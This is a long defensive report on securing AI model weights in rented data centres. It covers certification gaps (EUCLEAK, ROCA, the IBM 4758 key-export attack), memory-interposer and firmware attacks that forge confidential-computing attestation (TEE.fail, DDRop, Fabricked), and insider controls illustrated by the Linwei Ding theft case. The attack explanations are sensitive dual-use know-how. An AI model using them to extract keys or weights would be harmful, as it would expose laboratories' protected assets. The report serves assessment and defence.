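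BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, issues Common Criteria certificates and had certified many of these chips. It told the news site heise online that three Infineon TPMs had passed recertification with updated software. BSI (2024), its page for one of them, dated 2 October 2024, describes the new firmware as containing "optimizations and bugfixes" but does not mention that the previous version could leak keys, so a buyer could easily miss the significance of the recertification.

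BSI's certificate for an Infineon smart-card chip, issued a day earlier, is more troubling. It covers the chip with either version 3.34.000 or version 3.35.001 of an optional cryptographic library (BSI, 2024). Roche lists the first as vulnerable and the second as fixed. The certificate is valid only if the buyer follows BSI's conditions and the maker's guidance, which can limit how a component may be used, so the old library's inclusion does not prove that BSI considered it safe for signing. But a buyer who knew only that the chip had a certificate, valid until August 2028, could not tell which version it contained.

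Other certified products were affected too. Of the twelve certificates issued after Roche reported the flaw he showed in March 2025, he labelled nine "Vulnerable ECC Library". ECC is the elliptic-curve cryptography that ECDSA uses. The three without the label were for the TPMs. BSI's list of certified products, *Zertifizierte Produkte*, shows that the smart-card chip was recertified again in April 2025.

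Gematik, which runs Germany's digital health network, revoked its approval of the affected identity cards for health professionals in January 2025, according to heise online's *Digital Health*. The suppliers began exchanging the cards, and the authorities planned to block the old ones in stages. Idemia had made the cards on Infineon chips. Roche had noted that large card makers, including Idemia, usually write their own cryptographic libraries, so someone judging by Idemia's usual practice would have wrongly concluded that these cards were unaffected.

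BSI said German state documents such as identity cards did not use the vulnerable combination of chip and library, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. Yubico said it would decide case by case whether to replace YubiKeys, and the first customers to describe their experience said it had refused to replace theirs because the risk was low.

The AI laboratory might never hear of such a flaw through official channels. BSI told heise online that manufacturers who use certified parts inform their own customers about updates where necessary. In the rented data centre, Infineon would tell the server maker, the server maker might tell the operator, and the operator would have to remember to tell the laboratory. The laboratory would find out sooner by asking for the maker and firmware version of every TPM. Roche lists the fixed firmware versions for Infineon's current TPMs as 15.24,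 16.24, 17.24, 26.24 and 27.24.

BSI states in the same certification report that its vulnerability assessment does not rate cryptographic algorithms suitable for encryption and decryption, or their implementation, and refers to the law under which it works. An AI laboratory that wants a chip to unlock encrypted weights would need it to decrypt, so the laboratory should ask the vendor what other evidence supports that function.

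### ROCA, TPM-Fail and other missed flaws

An earlier attack, ROCA, also exploited a flaw in a certified Infineon library. Researchers published it in 2017, and it affected RSA, another common type of cryptographic key. Infineon's code chose the secret prime numbers behind each key in too regular a pattern, so for some key lengths an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key alone, without going near the device. Evaluators kept passing Infineon's chips for another seven years without noticing the leak that EUCLEAK exploited, which was in a different part of the company's cryptographic code.

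TPM-Fail, which Moghimi, Sunar and two colleagues published at a 2020 conference, resembles EUCLEAK more closely. The time that TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics took to produce a signature depended on the secret number k. By timing many signatures, an attacker could calculate the private key without opening the machine. The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate.

In his talk to cryptographers, Roche discussed two other cases alongside these TPMs. One was a chip from Inside Secure whose timing also varied with k. The other was the NXP chip in Google's Titan login key, which he and three colleagues had broken in 2021. NXP's signing code ran in constant time but did not mask k, and the team could recover some of k's bits from the chip's electromagnetic field. The attack took about ten hours with the device, and the team had to dissolve part of the chip's package with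 acid.

In all these signature attacks, the chip leaked information about k. Roche called ECDSA "certainly the most fragile" cryptographic method against side channels, but added that sound and efficient defences exist. Designers and evaluators had therefore missed a type of weakness that specialists already understood. Roche suggested that users choose a different signature method, such as RSA, where their software allows it, though after ROCA a buyer would want to know which library had generated the keys.

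### The IBM 4758: certified hardware, uncertified software

An attacker can also get past a certified device without finding any fault in the part that evaluators tested. Banks stored their keys in the IBM 4758, a card that fits inside a server. It was certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140, the highest level. Murdoch and colleagues describe its physical defenses, which included layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

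The evaluators had examined the hardware and the core software, but not the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the banking program that IBM supplied to run on the card. The CCA enforced the rule the banks cared about most, that no single employee should be able to learn a sensitive key. Whenever employees had to handle such a key outside the card, the CCA split it into two parts and gave each to a different person.

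In 2001 Mike Bond, one of the three Cambridge researchers, showed that one person could get round this. His attack depends on how banks strengthened an old encryption method, DES, whose 56-bit keys are short enough for a computer to find by trying them all. The stronger version, triple-DES, uses a 112-bit key made up of a left half, L, and a right half, R. It encrypts the data with L, decrypts the result with R, and encrypts again with L. Trying all the keys is hopeless when L and R are different, but if they are the same, the decryption cancels the first encryption and only ordinary DES remains. The designers intended this so that new equipment could communicate with old.

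The CCA had to support both lengths, so its authors added a restriction. The card would export a 112-bit key, to move it to another card, only if it first encrypted that key under another 112-bit key. It would refuse to use a 56-bit key for this, since an employee could break the short key and read the long one. The attack met that condition in five steps:

1. The employee asks the card to generate two separate 56-bit keys, A and B.
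2. The employee finds the value of each by trying every possibility. This took two days in 2001.
3. The employee gives the card a new 112-bit key with A as its left half and B as its right half. The card accepts it, because nothing in the CCA ties a left half to the right half it belongs with.
4. The employee asks the card to export the bank's sensitive keys under this new key. The card agrees, because the key is 112 bits long and its halves differ.
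5. The employee, who knows A and B, decrypts the exported keys on an ordinary computer.

The restriction relied on a 112-bit key being as hard to find as its length suggested. An attacker who has to find both halves, A and B, at once faces 2¹¹² possibilities, but finding them separately takes at most 2 × 2⁵⁶, or 2⁵⁷, tries. That is twice the work of breaking one old 56-bit key. Splitting the sensitive keys between two people did not help, because the card output each whole key in encrypted form.

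The FIPS certificate remained accurate because nobody opened the card or defeated its sensors. The attacker was an insider with permission to use the card, and each command they sent was allowed on its own. In 1970, Ware's task force warned that tests might not be able to establish that a certified part of a system is safe from an uncertified one. More than 40 years later, Murdoch and his co-authors knew of no general technique for judging systems built from components of differing trustworthiness.

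The operator's key-storage module could have the same gap. Some program has to enforce the AI laboratory's rule that only servers that pass remote attestation get the key. If that program runs on the module but outside the certified boundary, or on an ordinary server allowed to request keys from the module, the module's tamper sensors do nothing to enforce the rule. The laboratory should find the program and ask who has tested whether permitted commands can make it break the rule.

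### The Ingenico i3300: an evaluation without a certificate

The Ingenico i3300 was a terminal on which British shoppers entered their card's PIN. A criminal with the PIN and the card's details could copy the details to a magnetic-stripe card and use it in cash machines that could not read chips. Under the Common Criteria requirements, such terminals therefore either had to be very likely to detect any added tapping device or had to respond so that the tap did no harm.

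Murdoch and colleagues report that to tap the i3300 payment terminal, a criminal needed only to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. A compartment at the back was large enough to hide the recording equipment. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the terminal before the researchers published theirs in 2008.

Sellers advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated it and were refused a copy of the report, though both should be public under the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government certification body had taken part. The banks' trade association, APACS, ran the arrangement and called the devices it approved "Common Criteria evaluated", not "certified". Some vendors claimed their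 devices were certified anyway. GCHQ, the agency responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain, seemed uninterested in stopping them.

A certification body might also have missed the paperclip attack. But without one, nobody could threaten to revoke the laboratory's licence for poor work, and outsiders could not complain about a laboratory they could not identify. The evaluators had the relevant requirement in front of them, so they should have tested for the flaw.

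Buyers can easily guard against this failure by checking the certification bodies' public lists. If the operator calls a device "evaluated", "compliant" or "tested to" a standard but the device is not on any of them, the laboratory should treat it as uncertified until someone produces the report.

### Counting flaws across a whole register

A buyer comparing certificates would most like to know whether products with higher assurance have fewer flaws, and finding out requires comparing many products. Janovsky and colleagues, who run the sec-certs archive at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, attempted this in *sec-certs* (2024). They used software to read Common Criteria documents in bulk and match the certified products to a US government database of known vulnerabilities. They found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities.

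This is only a correlation. A vendor that pays for a demanding evaluation may also employ better engineers, and its product might have had fewer flaws even without the evaluation. Assurance levels also vary with the type of product. Firewalls tend to have large programs and an exposed network connection and are usually certified at low levels, while smart-card chips have small programs and are usually certified at high levels. If firewalls have more entries in the database, the reason may be their size rather than their lower assurance level.

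EUCLEAK shows how unstable such a count can be. On 2 September 2024, the day before Roche published it, no public database linked any of the 77 certificates in his table to the flaw. The next day, the flaw counted against all of them. A researcher who counts certificates would record 77 failures at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, while one who counts programming mistakes would record one. Both counts would be correct, but the researchers would draw opposite conclusions about those levels.

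Matching a flaw to the right products is also difficult. NinjaLab requested an entry in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities, but the request was rejected. MITRE, which runs the catalogue, used a different entry, and NinjaLab then asked it to update the description. A program that looks for Infineon's certificates will find them only if the description links the login device to the chip inside it, and the chip to the library.

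A fairer test would have the same researchers spend equal time attacking products of the same type that were evaluated at different levels. EUCLEAK took two years of work, which suggests that such a test would be expensive. Until someone funds one, the AI laboratory can use a register to find out whether a specific component has a known flaw, but should not expect it to show how much safety an extra level adds.

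### What the known breaks leave out

The published failures are a biased sample. If an evaluator finds a leak before a chip goes on sale, the maker can fix it without telling anyone outside the evaluation. Public certification reports describe the product that finally passed, so there is no count of flaws caught to compare with the flaws missed. Evaluators may have caught dozens of problems in Infineon's chips over those 14 years, or very few.

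Indirect evidence suggests that the chips were more secure than their reputation after EUCLEAK. Roche first looked for a weakness in the main step of the signature, where k is used most, and found nothing he could exploit. Kondziela tried for two weeks and called Infineon's secure element one of the hardest targets available. Both observations fit the view that evaluation made the chips strong, but they fit equally well if Infineon's engineers did so without it.

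Researchers also choose what to attack. Roche chose YubiKeys, which he considered the most widespread devices of their type, and he needed a similar chip on an open card to practise on. A certified chip that few people use, or that nobody can buy separately, may have worse flaws that no one is looking for. Failed attempts also go unreported. Roche gave up in the summer of 2023 after his first version of the attack did not work, and all of those certificates would still look sound if he had not returned to it early in 2024.

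Certification is hard to replace in some respects, such as having evaluators with access to the source code check a fix. Infineon offered to send Roche a TPM with the patched library so that he could check it. He declined because he could not easily have verified the fix without the source code, and he left the job to the evaluators, who could read it. Patched TPMs were certified within a month of his publication. He also urged people to keep using affected chips rather than products with no secure element, because a leak that takes physical access and laboratory equipment to exploit is a smaller danger than keeping keys in ordinary memory.

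Roche went further in his 2025 talk and said that there had been no real exploit of a side-channel attack on a certified product. This is fairly reassuring about common crime, because thieves who emptied bank accounts that way would leave victims and prompt investigations, which is how the i3300 attacks came to light. A foreign intelligence service that copied one key from one server would leave no such trail and would have every reason to keep the theft secret. Roche's statement therefore gives an AI laboratory some reassurance about a dishonest technician acting alone, but very little about a state-backed team.

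## Physical attacks on AI servers and edge devices

Even the best key-storage module cannot protect an AI laboratory's weights once a server has decrypted them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them from then on. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams broke this protection on Intel and AMD servers by placing a cheap circuit board next to the memory. Both companies replied that they had not promised to stop attackers with physical access.

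### What the protection relies on

The laboratory's software would run on the rented servers in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that behaves like a separate computer. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory. Intel's technology for this is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead. According to Asad and Grunseid, the hardware also detects when someone corrupts the memory or replaces its contents with old data.

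Nvidia extended the idea to accelerators with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). But Intel's documentation describes an accelerator as an incomplete TEE that depends on the one in the processor. The processor's TEE supplies the evidence needed to trust the accelerator. A customer therefore checks two signed reports, one about the virtual machine and one about the accelerator. If the processor's report is false, a genuine report from Nvidia's chip does not make the server safe.

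*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, lists what the customer still has to trust, including AMD's manufacturing, its handling of root keys and its firmware. The list also includes whoever physically hosts the machine, since tapping the memory wiring or opening the chip can defeat the protection. In a cloud, the host and the operator of the hypervisor are usually the same company, so the customer has to trust that company's staff not to tamper with the hardware even though the customer distrusts its software.

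### Why encrypted memory can leak

The processor encrypts each block of data using a secret key and the block's address in memory:

C = E(K, address, data)

Here K is the key, E is the encryption method, and C is the ciphertext, the scrambled data sent to the memory chips. The same data gives different ciphertexts at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes with time, so writing the same data to the same address again gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

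Suppose a program records at one memory address whether a customer has paid. Someone watching the wires sees one ciphertext through Tuesday and a different one from Wednesday. If they know the customer paid on Wednesday, they can read that entry from then on without learning the key.

A signing key can leak in a similar way. In ECDSA, the signature method that EUCLEAK attacked, anyone who learns the secret number k used for one signature can calculate the private key. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that the signing program processes k a few bits at a time, fetching the matching entry from a precomputed table for each group of bits. With four-bit groups, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k has 64 groups. An attacker who works out which ciphertext corresponds to which entry can read k group by group.

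Careful programming does not prevent this. Constant-time code takes the same steps whatever the secret is, which defeats timing attacks such as TPM-Fail. But *Obelix* (2025), a proposal for hiding such leaks, notes that constant-time programs are particularly vulnerable to attackers who can read ciphertexts. The values these programs write to memory still vary with the secret. Unmitigated Risk's timeline of attacks also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from ciphertexts.

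The remedy is to add something that changes with every write, such as a counter, so that the same data is encrypted differently each time. Intel's SGX for ordinary PCs did this. The processor then has to track these values, which *Obelix* describes as impractical for the gigabytes of memory that a virtual machine uses. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the stronger method so that it could raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A server running a large model needs the extra memory.

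### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers knew about the risk before they could exploit it cheaply. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed that an attacker could watch the unencrypted addresses that an SGX processor sent to memory and infer secrets from the pattern. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an estimate that the equipment cost about $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs could argue at the time that only a well-funded laboratory would attempt the attack.

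Two attacks in 2025 weakened that argument. Both use an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The boards cost $50 to $1,000, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment.

In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted traffic on an Intel SGX server without altering it, built a dictionary of ciphertexts, and extracted the keys that the server uses for attestation. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with those keys can pass off an unprotected computer as genuine SGX hardware and read whatever customers send to it.

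Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a board that makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can use one address to read or overwrite data stored under the other. The board cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, and the attack broke both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. BadRAM, an earlier version of the idea, used $10 of equipment in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM gets past the check for duplicate addresses that servers run at startup.

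WireTap says that its attack mainly breached confidentiality and that Battering RAM mainly breached integrity. In the rented data centre, the practical difference is the equipment, because WireTap needs a logic analyser, a laboratory instrument for recording digital signals, which a colleague might notice beside an open server. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory, so for a few weeks an operator with newer machines could have thought it was unaffected.

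### TEE.fail

TEE.fail appeared in October 2025 and extended eavesdropping to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built the board and the recording setup from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They tested Intel's fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's notice about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists fourth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors.

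The board can monitor only one of a server's many memory channels, so the attack required control of the operating system as well as physical access. The team used that control to steer the secret data into the monitored channel and to keep the protected program synchronized with the recording. A burglar without a login would therefore fail, but the operator's technician, who has one, could succeed.

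On Intel machines, attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on one Intel program, whose key certifies the keys that sign individual reports. Researchers extracted that key by observing a single signing operation on a fully patched machine. Intel's system rated the machine "UpToDate", the status that indicates to customers that a server is safe to trust.

AMD added a feature to Zen 5 that stops the hypervisor from viewing encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from tapping the memory wires. With the feature on, researchers still extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine.

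The Intel result matters more to the AI laboratory, because a thief who holds the Intel key can pass all three checks that the laboratory makes before sending its weights:

- The signature traces back to Intel, because the thief has the real key.
- The fingerprint matches the approved software, because the thief can write any fingerprint into the report.
- The nonce is the right one, because the thief receives it like any other server and signs it.

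The accelerator's own report did not prevent this either. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass the check for Nvidia's confidential computing while running two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, without TEE protection. They did this without breaking any Nvidia chip, because the check depended on a processor report that they could forge.

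A thief would gain much more from forging an attestation report than from intercepting the weights. By monitoring one memory channel, the thief would see only a fraction of the weights, in encrypted form. A forged report lets the thief persuade the laboratory to release the decryption key to a machine the thief controls. The forgery also works on any computer, so the thief can remove the board after extracting the key.

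TEE.fail requires bulky equipment and slows the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of it as a "three-minute attack", but that time cannot include the preparation. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research.

### DDRop and other attacks of 2026

The DDRop attack, made public in September 2026, removed most of those drawbacks. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a board that costs $159 in parts, runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. After that one visit, the attacker does everything else in software, again with control of the operating system or hypervisor. The team, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, has released the designs and the attack code.

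The board makes the memory discard a write without alerting the processor. The old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly because they were validly encrypted, so the processor can't detect that they are out of date. The researchers compare the memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates.

Asad and Grunseid's statement that the hardware detects old data is therefore wrong when the attacker has physical access. Intel had already acknowledged this in its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, writing that its memory encryption has "no integrity or anti-replay protection" against such attackers.

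On Intel TDX, the attackers aimed at the page tables, the lists that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. Trusted firmware fills a new table with blank entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the processor uses data that the attacker left there beforehand, and the attacker's own virtual machine can reach any address in the server. The researchers used this in two ways:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and put the original data back. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working. The victim kept running, and its attestation looked normal.
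- They started a rogue virtual machine and replaced its fingerprint with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed a report containing the false fingerprint.

Intel offers a stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, and had recommended it against attacks like Battering RAM. It blocks the debug-mode attack but not the forged fingerprint. Switching it on would protect virtual machines that are already running, but the AI laboratory could still send its key to an impostor. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited and that a simple software patch is not feasible.

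| Attack | Year | Memory | What the board does | Systems broken | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel SGX | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Makes two addresses lead to one place | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Records encrypted traffic | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |
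| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | Discards writes | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | $159 in parts |

A technician with an administrator's account may be able to attack a server with software alone. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. The firmware that starts the server should lock certain settings, but a malicious version can leave them open, which lets the attacker read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack succeeded every time. The researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and AMD has since issued firmware updates, but the flaw was open for some months while attestation reports looked sound.

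A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described another software attack, on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. It extracts the secret seed used to derive the key that signs a chip's attestation reports. A firmware update can block the extraction but cannot make a seed secret again once someone has copied it.

Attestation can also fail without a stolen key. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the usual way of combining attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker can silently divert the connection to a compromised machine, because the protocol checks which software is running but not where it is running. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

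### Why the makers exclude these attacks

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. Intel said such attacks had been outside the scope of its memory encryption since a 2021 publication, and that it would not request an entry in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Both companies took the same view of DDRop.

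They have reasonable grounds. A redesigned memory engine would have to handle terabytes without slowing the server too much, and it couldn't be added to chips already in use. Intel has told researchers that it can't fix the present engine with an update. Software can disguise repeated data instead, but TEE.fail expects that to be expensive. A processor also controls only a small part of the machine. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, pointed out that protecting a whole system would require the tamper defences found in key-storage modules.

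The makers also assume that the building is guarded. *TEE Anchor* (2026) agrees that an attacker has to install a board on the machine, and that a tightly guarded data centre is harder to attack than an unguarded site. This is the makers' strongest argument, and it is probably true of the largest cloud companies.

Schneier replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He has a point about how companies sell the technology. Wombatech (2025), in a copy of an Ars Technica article, listed several that promote TEEs without mentioning the exclusion of physical attacks. Meta described protection against anyone with physical access to the hardware, and Anthropic wrote that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". That is partly right, since encrypted memory defeats a thief who chills the memory chips and reads them elsewhere,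 but it does not stop someone who attaches a board to a running server.

The disagreement is about whether a customer can find out how well a site is guarded. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, but *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation report contains no evidence about it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, tampering during delivery, and government-compelled access as ways to get at a server in a proper data centre, and a guard at the front door stops none of these. Some proposals would tie a report to a known provider or location, but the customer would still need someone to examine the building.

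Tamper-resistant hardware might eventually settle the argument. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth among its most important goals and a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth. The separate entry for the module strongly suggests that the experts who ranked these goals did not think confidential computing already provided the same protection.

### When the owner is the attacker

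The makers' argument about guarded buildings does not apply to products sold to the public. A phone, camera or car that runs a model offline must contain the model's weights. Its owner can open it without breaking any access rule, study it for a year, and buy more to practise on. If the developer encrypts the weights, the device must also contain or receive the key.

Researchers at TU Berlin attacked the drive encryption on ordinary Windows PCs, which many people unlock with a PIN. After 32 wrong guesses, the computer imposes a ten-minute wait before each new one, so trying every six-digit PIN would take 19 years. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that the researchers cut this to 20 days.

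The attackers interfered with the counter, which sits on a separate memory chip. On some machines with Winbond's chips, a voltage glitch exposed a key that let a cheap board impersonate the chip and falsely confirm that the count had gone up. Only replacing the chip fixes this flaw. On some AMD machines, the attackers copied the chip's contents while the count was low and wrote them back later. As with DDRop, the processor accepted old data as current.

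The study examined stored files, not AI models, but a developer who ships encrypted weights inside a device relies on the same kind of parts to protect the key. The largest models are too big for such devices, so the risk is limited to smaller ones. If the AI laboratory releases a small model for phones, it should assume that a determined phone owner can copy the model, and it should not train into the model anything it needs to keep secret.

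### The laboratory's three claims

The claim about remote attackers still holds, because all the attacks on servers require control of the machine's own software, and those that use boards also require physical access to the inside of the cabinet. An outsider would first have to take over the hypervisor, which the claim already includes within the boundary for an assessor to test. Because of the diversion attacks, the laboratory should also verify each server's identity by ordinary means.

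The claim about the dishonest technician fails if it depends on the chips alone. DDRop requires almost exactly the access and equipment that the technician has under the claim. The designs are public, and the parts cost less than many people spend on a phone. The laboratory can record the identity of each rented processor and refuse reports from any other. This stops a thief from using a key stolen elsewhere, but not one extracted from a processor on the list.

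The state-backed team can do everything the technician can, so the claim about that team fails too. The team could also fit a board before delivery, when no camera in the data centre would record it.

Both claims can still be defended, but they now depend on who can open a cabinet, whether anyone watches, and whether someone inspects the memory slots afterwards.

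## Assessing defences against insiders

After the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026, the AI laboratory's claims about the dishonest technician and the state-backed team depend largely on people. Although an assessor cannot measure honesty the way a hardware laboratory measures a chip's leakage, they can find out how much one dishonest person could do alone and how soon a colleague would notice. The answers depend on ordinary administrative arrangements, such as who approves a request and who reads the logs, which can look sound on paper and fail in use.

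### What the assessor asks to see

Vetting means checking someone's background before giving them access. The assessor asks the operator for a list of everyone with a cabinet key or an administrator's account, picks some names, and compares the date each person's checks finished with the date they first had access. A technician who received a key in March but whose checks finished in May had access for two months without being vetted. Even perfect records can't show whether a foreign intelligence service recruited a technician three years into the job, because the checks covered only the years before the technician started.

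Under a policy of least privilege, people have only the access their work requires. RAND advises AI companies to restrict access to model weights by role and by privilege. The assessor should watch someone export the list of accounts and permissions from the system itself, since a list typed up for the audit may be incomplete. The usual weakness is indirect access. Three people may have permission to read the weights, while twenty others can restore the server's backups, reset the password of one of the three, or install software that runs with the same permission. An assessor who checks only the file's permissions will miss the other twenty. The laboratory also claimed integrity for its weights, so the assessor needs to know who can change the file as well as who can read it.

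Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve an action, such as releasing the key to the weights. The best test is for the assessor to ask one authorised person to release a test key alone, which the system should refuse. The rule can still be worthless if the second person approves every request without checking it. Approvals that regularly follow requests within four seconds suggest that nobody is reading them. An administrator may also be able to get around the rule alone by resetting a colleague's password or switching the rule off. In a passage that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty so that two people have less opportunity to collude.

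Some sites split the key itself, so that nobody holds all of it. In a two-of-five scheme, five people each hold a share and any two shares rebuild the key. The extra holders keep the site working when someone is ill, but they also give a recruiter more pairs to choose from. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each holder independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt. With only two holders, both would have to be corrupt, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. With five holders, the thieves need at least two of them:

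1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.1%

That is about ten times as high, though still a tenth of the risk with a single holder. The real risk would probably be higher, since one corrupt holder can recruit a friend.

The assessor asks for the signed record of the session in which the holders created the key shares. The assessor can't tell from that record whether one holder later lent a share to another before going on holiday, or whether a backup contains the whole key. Splitting the key also fails if the program that uses it has a flaw like the one that let a single employee export whole keys from the IBM 4758.

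Logs record who did what, and monitoring means that a person or program reads them in time to act. To test both, the assessor can open a test cabinet without a work order and see whether the event reaches the log, whether an alert follows, and how long staff take to respond. A log is poor evidence if the people whose actions it records can edit it. The technician in the laboratory's claim has an administrator's account on the host, so the host should immediately send its records to a system that the account cannot change. Monitoring can also fail when there are too many alerts to read. If software raises 400 alerts a day and two analysts close nearly all of them unread, the operator's records will still show every alert as dealt with.

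To check that people who leave lose their access, the assessor compares the personnel department's list of departures with the list of active accounts, badges and keys. Even if the operator closed every named account on the right day, it may not have changed a password that the whole maintenance team shares. Contractors are easy to miss because they may never have appeared in the personnel records.

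Suppliers' staff are the hardest to assess because another company holds their records. For an AI laboratory, they include the operator's technicians and the cooling engineers, cleaners and server repair staff the operator brings in. Thiergart and colleagues want a main contract's security requirements to apply to subcontractors too. The assessor can compare the names in the visitor log with those in the supplier's screening records, since a supplier may screen its regular engineer properly but send an unscreened replacement when something breaks at night.

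### A theft at Google

Linwei Ding's case shows how several of these controls can fail at a company with a large security budget. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about the hardware and software of its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors alleged that he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that by then he had set up a company in China that proposed to build systems for training large AI models.

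According to the original 2024 indictment, Google had badge readers and cameras at its buildings, logged activity on its network, and monitored some data transfers. Prosecutors alleged that Ding copied text from confidential files into a notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. This helped him avoid immediate detection. Mint puts the total at more than 500 files, and a 2025 indictment puts it at more than 1,000. Even the higher figure comes to about three files a day, which is easy to mistake for normal work.

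Vetting in 2019 could not have found a theft that began three years later. Closing Ding's accounts on his last day would not have helped much either, because he had finished uploading about eight months earlier. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his badge several times to make it look as though he was at the office. An auditor would not have caught this by comparing door records with the staff list, but might have by comparing door records with the places he logged in from.

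According to prosecutors, Ding also did not tell Google about his ties to two Chinese companies. A duty to report outside work does little against someone who lies, unless the employer checks what employees report against company registers or conference programmes.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he was sentenced to one day less than a year for the thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months. He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The US government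 has since imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). An assessor should not put much weight on the threat of prosecution if a theft on this scale leads to less than a year in prison.

Ding took documents, which are small. Monitoring the volume of outgoing traffic should work better against someone copying weights over the network, but it would not detect one of the operator's technicians carrying a disk out of the building.

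### RAND's control set for its third level

Assessors need a list of controls to check, and in August 2026 RAND published one for the third level of its scale. RAND adapted the 262 controls from the US government's main catalogue, NIST Special Publication 800-53, to protect model weights. They are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and they address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the set so that a company could adopt it in steps within six to twelve months.

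That period is a design aim, and evidence that the controls work would take longer. If the operator started today, the laboratory could expect a SOC 2 Type II report covering all the controls in nine months at the earliest, and perhaps in two years, because the auditor has to test them over months of operation. In the meantime, an assessor could examine each control's design as the operator introduced it.

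The set does not cover the laboratory's third claim, which concerns a state-backed team from RAND's fourth class. Someone would also have to assign responsibility for each control, since the operator runs the badges and cabinets and the laboratory runs the key release. A control on departing staff's access applies to both companies, so an assessor who visits only one will see only that company's part of it.

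Governments also have their own lists. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, selects and adapts controls against insiders for systems that handle classified information. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) is part of a British government scheme for assuring companies' personnel security. Only one of its seven headings covers initial screening. The others include risk assessment, monitoring, investigations and security culture. That balance seems right given the Ding case, in which the damage began years after hiring.

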